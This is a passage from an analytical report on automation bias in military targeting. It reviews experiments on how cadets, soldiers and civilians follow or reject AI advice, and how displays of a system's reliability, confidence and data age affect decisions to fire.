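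The base had also changed, with new walls, gates and probable guard positions. Across thousands of sites, simple change detection would therefore produce many alerts, mostly about places that were still military. Checking addresses against public maps and directories would take fewer resources and would have produced a much clearer warning here. An enemy could plant a false listing to protect a real depot, so a person should review any target that matches a civilian listing, rather than the system removing it automatically.

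Central Command may have skipped the optional vetting. A mandatory second review would have addressed that, but its value depends on what the reviewer sees. If five reviewers each have a fresh image and an independent 50% chance of noticing the school, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). If all five read the same old label, and it gives no hint of a school, they would all miss it. The repeated reviews after 2019 may have relied on the same old label in this way.

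None of these measures would have delivered the analyst's note. The Pentagon needed to link the tool that held the note to the official target database, so that a report of a school automatically suspended the target until someone resolved the conflict. This is the simplest of the proposals and perhaps the most likely to have worked, since an analyst had already done the difficult part, identifying the school, in 2019. Commanders who were willing to bypass a warning about old data might have bypassed this one too, although an alert about a school would have been much harder to dismiss.

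## Experiments on whether operators follow wrong advice

Without the logs and orders, outsiders cannot tell whether the officers who approved bad targets in Gaza and Minab trusted their software too much. Experimenters can test for over-trust directly, because they know which advice is wrong and can leave participants free to reject it. In some experiments people usually deferred to a machine that disagreed with them, and in others they mostly ignored it. These results seem to conflict partly because the researchers counted different things.

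### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and compared the taper of the wings, the wing tips and the tail with a guide to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

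Participants first practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. Ten timed pictures followed. For the first five, they had ten seconds and could partly see every feature. For the last five, they had seven seconds, and one feature was completely hidden.

After each answer, a "team member" offered a recommendation, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the team member was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its recommendation was right. In some trials the team member was unreachable and the first answer stood. About half the recommendations were wrong, so the advice was no more accurate than a coin toss, but participants had no way to know that.

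Participants changed their answer in 23% of the trials with advice. Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how this varied with a person's background in AI, which they scored from quiz questions, familiarity with the subject and experience with software. After AI advice, people with the least background switched 20% of the time, those with some background switched up to 25% of the time, and those with the most switched 16% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

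The curve shows how often people relied on the AI, but not how often they relied on it too much, because it counts a switch from a wrong answer to a right one the same as a switch from right to wrong. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of outcome-changing switches that were improvements rose from about half at the lowest level of AI background to nearly 70% at the highest. This suggests that knowing about AI helps people choose when to listen to it. However, few people were at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both quiz questions fully right.

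Many participants also had good reason to want help. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, or 53%, while guessing would give 50%. Someone who is guessing does no worse on average by taking advice, even bad advice. People who got every practice picture wrong switched answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

The effect also occurred with human advisers. The extensively tested human was the most persuasive of the four kinds of adviser. Among advisers still in training, people preferred the AI to the human.

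### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for automation bias only in the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice against the guide.

| Easier trials with AI advice | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
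|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Adjusted rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials counted as algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The cadets' error rate is 3.9% or 8.3%, depending on the denominator. The lower figure is the number of errors divided by all the easier trials with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. The higher figure comes from a statistical model of the 870 trials in which the advice was wrong, adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice score. The adjustment makes little difference. If the advice was wrong in half of the cadets' 516 trials, their 20 errors give an unadjusted rate of 7.8%. The higher figures are the relevant ones for understanding what happens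 when a system makes a mistake.

Even 8.3% is probably a little low, because it includes trials in which the cadet's first answer was already wrong. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice in those trials agreed with the cadet and gave them nothing to change. If cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, wrong advice would have contradicted them in about 199 trials, and they would have switched in 10% of those. The civilians scored only 52% during practice, so wrong advice probably contradicted them less often, and the true gap between the groups may be wider than the table shows.

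The cadets were clearly harder to mislead than the civilians, but the reason is much less certain. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in decision-making and AI may be responsible, but accept that they can't prove it. Cadets scored higher on AI background, at 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 for the civilians. But in the model, neither AI background nor stated trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. If knowledge of AI protected the cadets, this index did not measure the relevant knowledge.

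The groups differed in other ways too. West Point selects its cadets, and those in the study earned bonus marks worth only 0.1% of their course total. The civilians answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, when people had seen less of AI.

The best evidence for the training explanation is that cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5% of the time when it had been tested extensively and 4.6% when it was still in training, while the young civilians barely distinguished between the two. An officer should respond to that kind of information, but the cadets may also have just read the screen more carefully.

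Cadets changed their answers almost as often on a human analyst's advice (6.1%) as on an AI's (6.5%). The automation bias reported in the experiment may therefore be a general willingness to take advice.

### Why the 44% figure does not measure aversion

According to the table, both groups rejected correct advice in nearly half of the trials, but this figure almost certainly includes trials in which participants did not reject any advice. If the figure were correct, algorithm aversion would be a far bigger problem than automation bias, which is roughly what Kahn and colleagues conclude.

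The paper defines following advice as switching to it, and it counts a failure to follow correct advice as aversion. If a cadet correctly answers "friendly", the AI also recommends "friendly", and the cadet keeps the answer, the cadet has agreed with the AI but has not switched.

The paper's count of aversion appears to include trials in which the AI did not contradict the participant's first answer. The cadets received correct advice in about 258 trials, and the paper counts 229 of these, or 89%, as aversion. If the AI had contradicted the cadet in all 229, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in at least 89% of the trials with correct advice, although they had just scored 77% on the same two-way choice. The civilians would have been wrong about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

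We can roughly estimate how often cadets really rejected correct advice. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, correct advice contradicted them in about 59 trials. They switched in about 29 of these and stuck to a wrong answer in the other 30. That is half of the trials in which they could have shown aversion, but only 6% of all trials. The estimate is very sensitive to the assumed accuracy of their first answers. If 85% were right, cadets stuck to a wrong answer in only about 10 of 39 trials. Either way, the data do not support the claim that aversion was about ten times as common as bias among cadets.

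Even sticking to a wrong answer is weak evidence of distrust in a machine, because a person who feels sure of what they saw will also ignore a colleague or a manual. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest letting participants actively dismiss a recommendation or measuring their trust before and after. Comparing the machine's advice with identical human advice also helps, and in that comparison the cadets showed almost no preference for either source.

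The experiment could not measure omission errors because participants had no chance to revise their answer when no advice came. The result therefore does not show how often an officer would notice a launcher that triggered no alert.

### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave participants a task in which they could not check the advice. Each participant played a drone operator and saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

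After the participant's first answer, a robot agreed or disagreed. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed in half of the 12 rounds, regardless of who was right. It had warned at the start that it could make mistakes. The researchers had shown participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike to make them take the task seriously. Participants did not learn during the task whether any answer was correct.

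| | Students in a laboratory (135) | US adults online (423) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

This is a large effect, although accuracy fell only in the half of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Across all rounds, the students' accuracy would have fallen from 72% to about 63%.

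Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. That is correct in the sense that the advice was worthless and people followed it. It doesn't mean that they were being foolish. Suppose a participant is 55% sure of an answer, which was about the average confidence, and assumes that the robot is right 75% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, then when the two disagree:

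P(robot is right) = (0.75 × 0.45) ÷ (0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.55) = 0.71

A person with those beliefs should switch. The 75% figure was wrong, but participants had no way to correct it. In the online experiment, they rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. People who thought the robot was more intelligent deferred to it more often.

Participants used what little evidence they had. Students who kept their answer had been 66% confident in it on average, compared with 49% for those who changed it. Participants were also more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a correct one.

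The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. Online, people reversed their decisions 67.9% of the time with an animated humanoid that talked and gestured, and 65.1% of the time with a machine that gave its verdicts in a text box. A plain display therefore would not have prevented most of these reversals, and real targeting software looks more like the text box than the humanoid.

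The experiments had no human adviser for comparison. Unsure participants might have deferred just as much to a confident colleague, so the experiments show deference to bad advice but not that a machine increased it. The participants were students and online volunteers with no particular military training, and their task was a memory puzzle that did not resemble real target identification. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge this difference between the tasks and recommend repeating the work with soldiers and police.

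### A replica of an Israeli targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky studied more realistic decisions in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the plan, which was to give participants simulated targets and vary whether the intelligence came from AI or human analysts.

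Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from the AI, especially when they expected many civilian casualties. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias and that more detailed information eliminated the difference in approval. The study's abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), says only that the aversion was reduced. Neither gives the size of the difference. With 2,015 participants, a difference of a few percentage points could be statistically significant without changing many decisions.

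This is the best evidence so far against the assumption that officers automatically defer to a machine. The participants were military personnel using a realistic interface, and the comparison with human analysts isolates the effect of the source of the advice, which Holbrook's experiments could not do.

But if the AI's targets were less reliable than the analysts', approving fewer of them was good judgment. One can't call the preference for human intelligence algorithm aversion without knowing which strikes were justified.

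The comparison also can't show whether officers approved too many strikes from both sources. Suppose 60% of the targets from each source are valid, and officers approve 80% of the human analysts' proposals and 70% of the AI's. They trust the AI less than the analysts but still approve too many proposals from both. A finding of "no automation bias" would then mean only that officers didn't defer to the AI more than to the analysts.

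It is also unclear whether extra detail helps. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, participants in the second experiment saw three pieces of source data, and approvals were higher among men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary. The abstract describes the extra detail as leading to more thoughtful evaluations, which would be an improvement if officers used it to separate strong cases from weak ones. If it simply raised approvals, it could make a bad recommendation more persuasive, for example when half of the calls and movements listed for a man belong to his phone's previous owner.

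The Israeli result also seems to conflict with Abraham's account of 20-second reviews of the names Lavender produced. Both could be true, because the officers in the war described pressure from their superiors, whereas the participants in the experiment were free to refuse.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

The Australian Army published a smaller study of software that draws labels on video, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited trainee officers to play the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a reconnaissance team. In clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone. The trainee could shoot or hold fire. Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong ones and some had none.

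In the first round, with 54 trainees, the labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected the footage was so clear that nobody needed the labels, so they darkened and blurred it for a second group of 27. Correct decisions fell from 78% to 69%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

Trainees made enough errors that labels could have helped a lot. One of the harmless objects was an unusually shaped camera. In the study's model, when the screen showed a wrong label, trainees shot a person in military clothing holding this camera about two-thirds of the time in clear footage and four-fifths of the time in blurred footage.

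The paper nevertheless describes the trainees as hesitant to shoot, because it reports that in clear footage they decided correctly 96% of the time when they should have held fire and 69% of the time when they should have shot. Those figures don't match the camera results, but they do if 96% is the share of decisions to hold fire that were correct and 69% is the share of shots that were correct. On that reading, the trainees shot about four in ten of the unarmed people in clear footage and about half in blurred footage.

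The finding of no effect is weak, especially for the blurred footage, where 27 people each watched 12 clips. In one set of blurred clips, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label. That difference was not statistically significant, and wrong labels are unlikely to help that much. But if a 17-point difference can't be distinguished from chance, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers, writing for the Australian Army Research Centre, say it would be "too hasty" to conclude that such tools make no difference in real operations.

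In questionnaires, many trainees reported that they stopped trusting the software once they saw it make a mistake, even when its later labels were correct. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues take this as a sign that trust in AI is fragile. But the design made roughly half of the labels wrong, so ignoring them was sensible. The team suggests setting the software's accuracy at 80% in future, which would better test whether people give up on a useful tool too soon.

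The clips without labels don't measure omission errors, because a missing label misleads operators only if they expect the software to mark every threat. These trainees knew that some clips would have no labels, so they had no reason to take a missing label as a sign that there was no threat.

### Why the results differ

Part of the gap between these rates comes from their different denominators. Horowitz and Kahn's 23% is a share of all trials with advice, while Holbrook's 58% and 67% are shares of only the trials in which the robot disagreed. In Horowitz and Kahn's task, random advice would contradict the first answer half the time. If people almost never switched when the adviser agreed with them, as in Holbrook's experiments, they switched in about 46% of disagreements, which is much closer to Holbrook's figures but still lower.

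The ability to verify the advice probably explains most of the remaining difference between the results. Cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, and Australian trainees could watch the object in someone's hand. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol that had been on the screen for less than a second. The least confident of them were the most likely to give way to the advice, and Horowitz and Kahn found the same pattern among people who did badly in practice rounds. Real targeting includes both situations. An analyst with a clear video feed can check the advice, as the trainees could, but one who sees a score of 80% beside a stranger's name is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants.

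Feedback on errors also affects how much operators trust a system. The Australian trainees could see when a label was wrong, and many stopped trusting the software. Holbrook's participants never saw the robot make a mistake, so they had no reason to trust it less. Operators may therefore distrust a system whose errors are obvious and trust one whose errors are worse but hidden. Maven's first users in Somalia could see its labels flicker and switched it off, whereas Lavender's users would rarely have found out whether a dead man had been a militant.

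High stakes seem to make people more cautious about killing on a machine's advice. Israeli personnel were most reluctant to accept intelligence from the AI when many civilians might die. Holbrook's participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". But they still deferred to the machine in most disagreements, even after seeing pictures of children who might die, so caution did not make up for having no evidence of their own.

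The effect of time pressure remains largely untested. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had a shorter time limit and a hidden feature and came later in the sequence, so any of these could explain the difference. Holbrook showed pictures only briefly but gave participants unlimited time to answer. Some Australian trainees found their clips so slow that they felt no urgency. None of these three experiments shows how the same officer, given the same evidence, would decide with one minute instead of ten.

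### Weeks with a system that is usually right

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian session about 20, but an officer may use a targeting system for months. The advice in the aircraft, drone and Australian experiments was also right only about half the time, and an army would be unlikely to keep a system that inaccurate.

More accurate systems may produce more automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This fits Hawley's account of Patriot crews, for whom a long run of correct results made checking seem unnecessary.

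An operator who checks 100 recommendations and finds them all correct can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%, so checking less is a reasonable way to save time. But this experience, like a confidence figure measured in clear air, is a poor guide once conditions change, and the operator may not notice the change.

Suppose an officer reviews 50 recommendations a day for four weeks, and the system is right 98% of the time. Of 1,400 recommendations, 28 are wrong. If the officer accepts 8% of the wrong ones, as the cadets did, the officer approves about two bad targets. If habit raises that rate to 50%, the officer approves 14. The West Point experiment supports the 8% rate for a cadet's first day with an unfamiliar adviser, but it can't show what the rate would be after weeks of use.

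Long use could also make operators better than newcomers at catching the software's mistakes, if they regularly get reliable feedback on outcomes and learn which kinds of target it gets wrong. Operators who hear nothing after a strike may take the silence as confirmation and grow more confident without having learned anything.

Survey experiments also leave out the organisation around the operator. Participants have no commander who counts their approvals or asks why the target list is short. They also know that researchers are studying their judgment, which may encourage them to use more of it than they otherwise would. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments on whole teams to study procedures that call for staff to trust an algorithm too much.

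More senior officers may behave differently from cadets, but surveys of their attitudes will not establish whether they do. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what would lead them to trust AI in strategic decisions. Their answers are useful for predicting what they will support or buy, but are weaker evidence of whether they would catch a mistake, since the West Point results showed no link between people's stated views of AI and their tendency to follow wrong advice.

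A more realistic test would have experienced officers spend several weeks of exercises using a system that is right 98% of the time. The experimenters would tell them the outcome of only some cases, as happens in war, and then degrade one sensor without warning. They would count the false targets that officers approved and the real ones that officers missed because no alert appeared. They would also need a second group that gets its advice from human analysts with the same error rate, to separate trust in machines from trust in any source that has usually been right.

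## Displays that show how reliable the system is

Participants in most of those experiments had to guess how often the machine was wrong, but a display could show them the error rate. Canadian researchers tested this idea on an infantry device that has the same weakness as identification friend or foe (IFF) in aircraft.

### The rifle-mounted interrogator

When a soldier aims at someone, a device on the rifle can send a laser query to a transponder on the person's helmet. A reply identifies the person as a friend, but if there is no reply, the soldier still can't tell whether the person is a friend.

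Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises three experiments by Wang, Neyedli, Jamieson and Hollands, who published their main results in 2009 and 2011. In one, participants relied more on a combat identification aid the more they trusted it, but they were bad at estimating how often it was right. When the researchers told them the true figure, they relied on the aid about as much as they should have. In another, people's trust changed with how the aid was activated and how it signalled, but their reliance generally did not. A questionnaire about trust would therefore be a poor test of whether a new display changes reliance.

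The last experiment compared ways of showing the reliability figure, including a graphic that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell and a gauge that showed reliability as a proportion. The dimming graphic made people better at telling friends from enemies. People also relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both the aid's answer and its reliability than when the two appeared separately. This makes sense because someone aiming a rifle has little time to check a second display.

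In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 US military police soldiers fired live ammunition from rifles fitted with an automatic combat identification aid that was right either 100% or 60% of the time, while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability affected friendly fire, but neither significantly changed how many threats the soldiers missed. Using the aid did not noticeably slow them down.

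### Signal detection theory

Researchers need a standard to judge whether someone relied on an aid "about as much as they should have". The Canadian team took theirs from signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity from response threshold, while an error count mixes them together. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell enemies from friends. The response threshold is how much evidence the person wants before shooting. A cautious soldier and a hasty one may have the same sensitivity, but the cautious one will shoot fewer friends and let more enemies go.

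Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, calculate sensitivity, written d′, from the share of enemies a person shoots at (the hit rate) and the share of friends (the false-alarm rate):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who shoots at 84% of enemies and 16% of friends has a sensitivity of about 2, and someone who cannot tell them apart has a sensitivity of 0.

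The best threshold depends on how common enemies are and how bad each mistake is. If F is the cost of shooting a friend and M is the cost of letting an enemy go, the soldier should shoot when

P(evidence if enemy) ÷ P(evidence if friend) > (friends ÷ enemies) × (F ÷ M)

This is the earlier rule for recommending an attack, rearranged to show how strong the evidence has to be.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 friends and 1,000 enemies pass a checkpoint one at a time. A soldier queries each person's transponder, spares anyone who replies and judges the rest by eye, with a sensitivity (d′) of 2. Shooting a friend is four times as bad as letting an enemy go. If 5% of friendly transponders have failed, 50 friends and all 1,000 enemies don't reply. The likelihood ratio, enemy to friend, above which the soldier should shoot is then (50 ÷ 1,000) × 4, or 0.2. The soldier should therefore shoot a person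 who doesn't reply unless that person's appearance is more than five times as likely in a friend as in an enemy.

If 40% of the transponders have failed, there are 400 silent friends and the threshold rises to 1.6. The soldier should then shoot only if the figure's appearance is at least 1.6 times as likely in an enemy as in a friend.

| | 5% failed | 40% failed, threshold still 0.2 | 40% failed, threshold raised to 1.6 |
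|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a silent figure is an enemy | 95% | 71% | 71% |
| Friends shot | 21 | 169 | 43 |
| Enemies shot | 964 | 964 | 778 |

A soldier who doesn't know about the failures will keep the old threshold and shoot eight times as many friends. Raising the threshold spares 126 friends but lets another 186 enemies through. The soldier's eyesight is equally good in all three columns. The soldier needs to know the failure rate, which can't be inferred from silence but could be shown on a display.

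The Canadian team calculated the ideal threshold for each condition and compared it with participants' behavior. Participants who shot at silent figures more readily than the ideal threshold warranted were relying too much on silence. This measures over-reliance better than counting how often people follow advice, because it accounts for how good the advice is.

The measure assumes that participants accept how heavily the experimenters weight each kind of error. Someone who gives more weight to sparing friends will seem to rely on the aid too little. In Bryant and Smith's pilot studies, for example, people worried so much about shooting friends that they hardly behaved as soldiers at a checkpoint would. The researchers therefore told later participants that the enemies were on their way to attack an orphanage.

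Expectations can also shift the threshold. Bryant describes a simulated patrol in which 28 Canadian reservists sometimes read a warning beforehand of a general threat in the area. After the warning, they reported more enemies but were not significantly better at spotting real ones, and mistook slightly more friends and neutral people for enemies.

### Early studies of changing confidence

An aid's reliability can change from one minute to the next, so a single figure learned in training may not help. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter tested a display of an aid's changing confidence with 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator. A neural network advised the pilots on how to handle icing, which requires different responses depending on where on the aircraft the ice forms. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others also saw its current confidence and how that had changed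 over time.

Pilots with the changing display stalled less often and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. These results are encouraging for targeting, although an officer approving a strike usually can't find out within seconds whether the decision was right, as a pilot responding to ice can.

In an earlier icing experiment with 27 pilots, accurate advice helped, but pilots given inaccurate advice did worse than those with no aid. The harm was greatest when the display showed pilots what to do instead of describing the ice, and when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

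*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with university students. The students first assumed that an automated aid was reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust, whether or not the aid deserved it. An explanation such as "shadows confuse the detector" is therefore useful only if it helps the operator pick out the cases to doubt. Otherwise it may just lead the operator to excuse errors.

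### Soldiers shown a threat estimate

The recent test closest to a soldier's job is a US Army laboratory study, *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024). It put 36 active-duty soldiers in virtual reality and analysed data from 29. The soldiers had to decide from camouflage pattern whether a figure walking towards them from 50 or 75 metres away was a friend or an enemy, while also watching nearby windows for a civilian.

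In one condition, software only drew a box around the figure. In the others, it also showed an estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy, as either a bar or a row of ten dots. An estimate of 75% filled three-quarters of the bar or eight of the dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached. Gardony and colleagues chose dots because many people understand "eight out of ten" better than a percentage.

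Neither display clearly reduced errors overall, but both may have changed how readily soldiers called a figure an enemy. With only the box, soldiers were reluctant to call a figure with a clear camouflage pattern an enemy, probably because the Army trains them to avoid friendly fire. For distant figures, that caution disappeared with the bar or dots. An estimated 18% of "enemy" judgments about such figures were wrong with the box alone, compared with 33% with the dots.

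Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when they could not see well. If so, they relied on it when it was least accurate. They took 3.3 seconds on average to answer, so many probably decided before the estimate had settled. The evidence is fairly weak, because the uncertainty ranges around 18% and 33% overlap and a programming error delayed the distant figures by about a second. Still, an army should not assume that showing uncertainty makes soldiers more careful.

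### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments use civilian tasks and have produced mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people performed significantly better when they saw the AI's confidence, though some doubted whether they could trust the figure. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier work in which showing confidence scores made people more likely to accept high-scoring recommendations. It also cites Rechkemmer and Yin's finding that people give more weight to the accuracy they have observed than to a system's stated confidence. An operator who has watched a system succeed all week may therefore pay little attention when its confidence drops.

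According to the same review, hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy. In signal detection terms, it raised their threshold for accepting an answer but not their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A warning attached to every recommendation would probably do the same. To raise sensitivity, a display has to mark the recommendations that are more likely to be wrong.

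A confidence display can also change how sure people feel. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was certain and 5.6 when it was not. Whether the AI's advice was correct made a smaller difference, about 5.8 against 5.7. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) warns that if people's confidence moves towards the AI's, they may become surer without becoming more accurate. This effect would weaken an officer's doubt, which is one of the few checks on targeting software.

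### What each kind of display can reveal

Designers can show several kinds of reliability information, which catch different errors and take up different amounts of the operator's attention.

| Display | Error it can reveal | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | A system that is generally poor | Very little, since operators read it once |
| Confidence for each case | A weakly supported recommendation | A glance at every case |
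| Sensor-condition warning | A failed or degraded input | An interruption whenever it appears |
| Age of the data | A position or record that may be out of date | A glance, plus working out what may have changed |
| Disagreement between sources | A fault in at least one source | An investigation into which source is wrong |

An overall accuracy figure, like an average calibration error, can hide poor performance in haze. If the system has been tested in both clear air and haze, showing a separate accuracy figure for each would take almost no extra effort.

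A confidence score for each case can distinguish a strong recommendation from a weak one, even when both come from the same sensor on the same day. The score does not reveal a fault that the software has failed to detect, and an operator with a long queue may stop reading the scores.

One sensor warning can change how an operator should interpret many contacts at once. On *Gettysburg*, a warning about IFF would have given the crew less reason to think that each aircraft on the screen that hadn't replied was hostile. Such a warning is more useful if it reads "friendly aircraft may not reply" rather than "IFF fault", because the operator doesn't have to work out the consequence.

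Bryant and Smith's experiments show why the age of data is harder to use than it seems. Twenty-four volunteers, mostly laboratory staff and students, guarded a simulated checkpoint, sometimes with a handheld map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots. When the dots were up to date, the map worked about as well as a rifle-mounted interrogator. Both aids helped the volunteers shoot more enemies and fewer friendly soldiers than they did unaided.

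A second group of 24 then used the map with a ten-second delay. They still shot more than 90% of enemies, but they shot significantly more friends. Telling them about the delay made no significant difference.

Bryant and Smith report that the delay made people more willing to shoot but did not significantly reduce their sensitivity (their ability to tell targets from non-targets). The second finding is hard to accept. If the hit rate stays at 95% while the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 20%, for example, sensitivity falls from 3.3 to 2.5. The study was probably too small to measure the drop reliably.

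The warning's failure is also not conclusive, because every participant did the unwarned round first and may have carried habits into the warned one. The task was difficult even for someone who remembered the delay. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 metres in ten seconds, so the participant had to imagine where each dot might have gone while deciding whether to shoot. A 15-metre circle around each dot on the map could have shown this range.

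That remedy has limits. Bryant and Smith write that real tracking systems typically lag by several minutes. After three minutes the circle would have a radius of 270 metres and might cover half a village. It would correctly show that a friend might be in the area, but it would not help the soldier find one. For a building, as at Minab, no circle can show what may have changed, so the display can only give the date of its information.

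A display can show operators when its sources disagree. On the *Vincennes*, a display that put the "F-14" label beside the civilian transponder code and rising altitude might have prompted someone to look again. But people don't always handle disagreement well. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, by Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, people screening X-ray images received simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person, and they often ignored good advice from both. Relying on their own judgment is reasonable for people who can see the image clearly, but less so for an officer who has only two conflicting database entries.

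Trained crews may handle conflicting displays better. In a flight simulation, 15 pairs of pilots used weather displays that sometimes disagreed. They trusted the aircraft's own radar more than the weather picture sent from the ground, but still used both, and often chose to fly around the weather. Pilots can usually take that cautious option, but an air-defence crew with a minute to decide has no equivalent. A display that shows sources disagree would therefore help the crew more if it also showed which source had been unreliable that day.

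### When the displayed confidence is wrong

The main objection to these displays is that bad data can corrupt the displayed confidence as well as the recommendation. A prominent but misleading confidence figure could do more harm than no figure, because it gives the operator a reason to stop checking.

People can learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence figure under some conditions. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI was right about which colour of moving dots was more numerous. There were equal numbers of each colour, so participants could rely only on the AI's stated confidence. After each of 50 rounds, they found out whether their judgment had been correct.

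One group saw an overconfident AI. At first they accepted 62% of its wrong answers, but by the last ten rounds they accepted only 19%. Li and Steyvers modelled this learning with an equation that converts the AI's stated confidence, c, into the accuracy a person believes it has, v:

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to changes in its confidence. Both change after each round by an amount that depends on how wrong the person's expectation was. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69, so a typical participant would have read a stated confidence of 70% as about a 77% chance of being right. In the overconfident condition, the experiment's settings imply that an AI showing 70% was right about a quarter of the time.

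Another group saw an AI that was more often right when its confidence was low. By the last 20 rounds, 44% of this group still had not learned to judge it well, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. Something similar could happen in war if an enemy builds convincing decoys and hides the real launchers, because the software might then be most confident about the decoys.

This is good evidence that people can learn through practice to correct for an AI that is consistently overconfident. However, the participants got immediate feedback every time, and the AI's bias never changed. Targeting staff rarely get such feedback, and the software's overconfidence may vary with the fog. An officer who had learned in clear weather to subtract 20 points from the software's confidence score could still be badly wrong an hour later if fog had set in.

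One proposal is to base the warning on something other than the network's score, such as a separate check of the sensor. Gardony and colleagues describe software that estimates how far an input lies outside what the network has learned, and either shows that uncertainty or withholds the label. This is better than relying on the score alone, but in the radar experiments described earlier, the unfamiliar images were often not the ones the network got wrong.

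Designers could also show how many tests a figure is based on. Suppose a detector has been right in nine of ten tests in fog. Its true accuracy in fog could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to nearly 100%. Displaying "nine of ten fog tests" instead of "90%" would let the operator see how limited the evidence is. If nobody has tested the detector in fog, the screen should give no percentage.

### False-alarm fatigue

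More warnings mean more false ones, and operators who see many false warnings start to ignore them. Researchers distinguish between compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which means assuming that nothing is wrong when no alarm sounds. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found in 2007 that false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. An operator who has dealt with dozens of false sensor warnings may therefore stop trusting the display even when it shows no warning, and waste time checking sensors that work.

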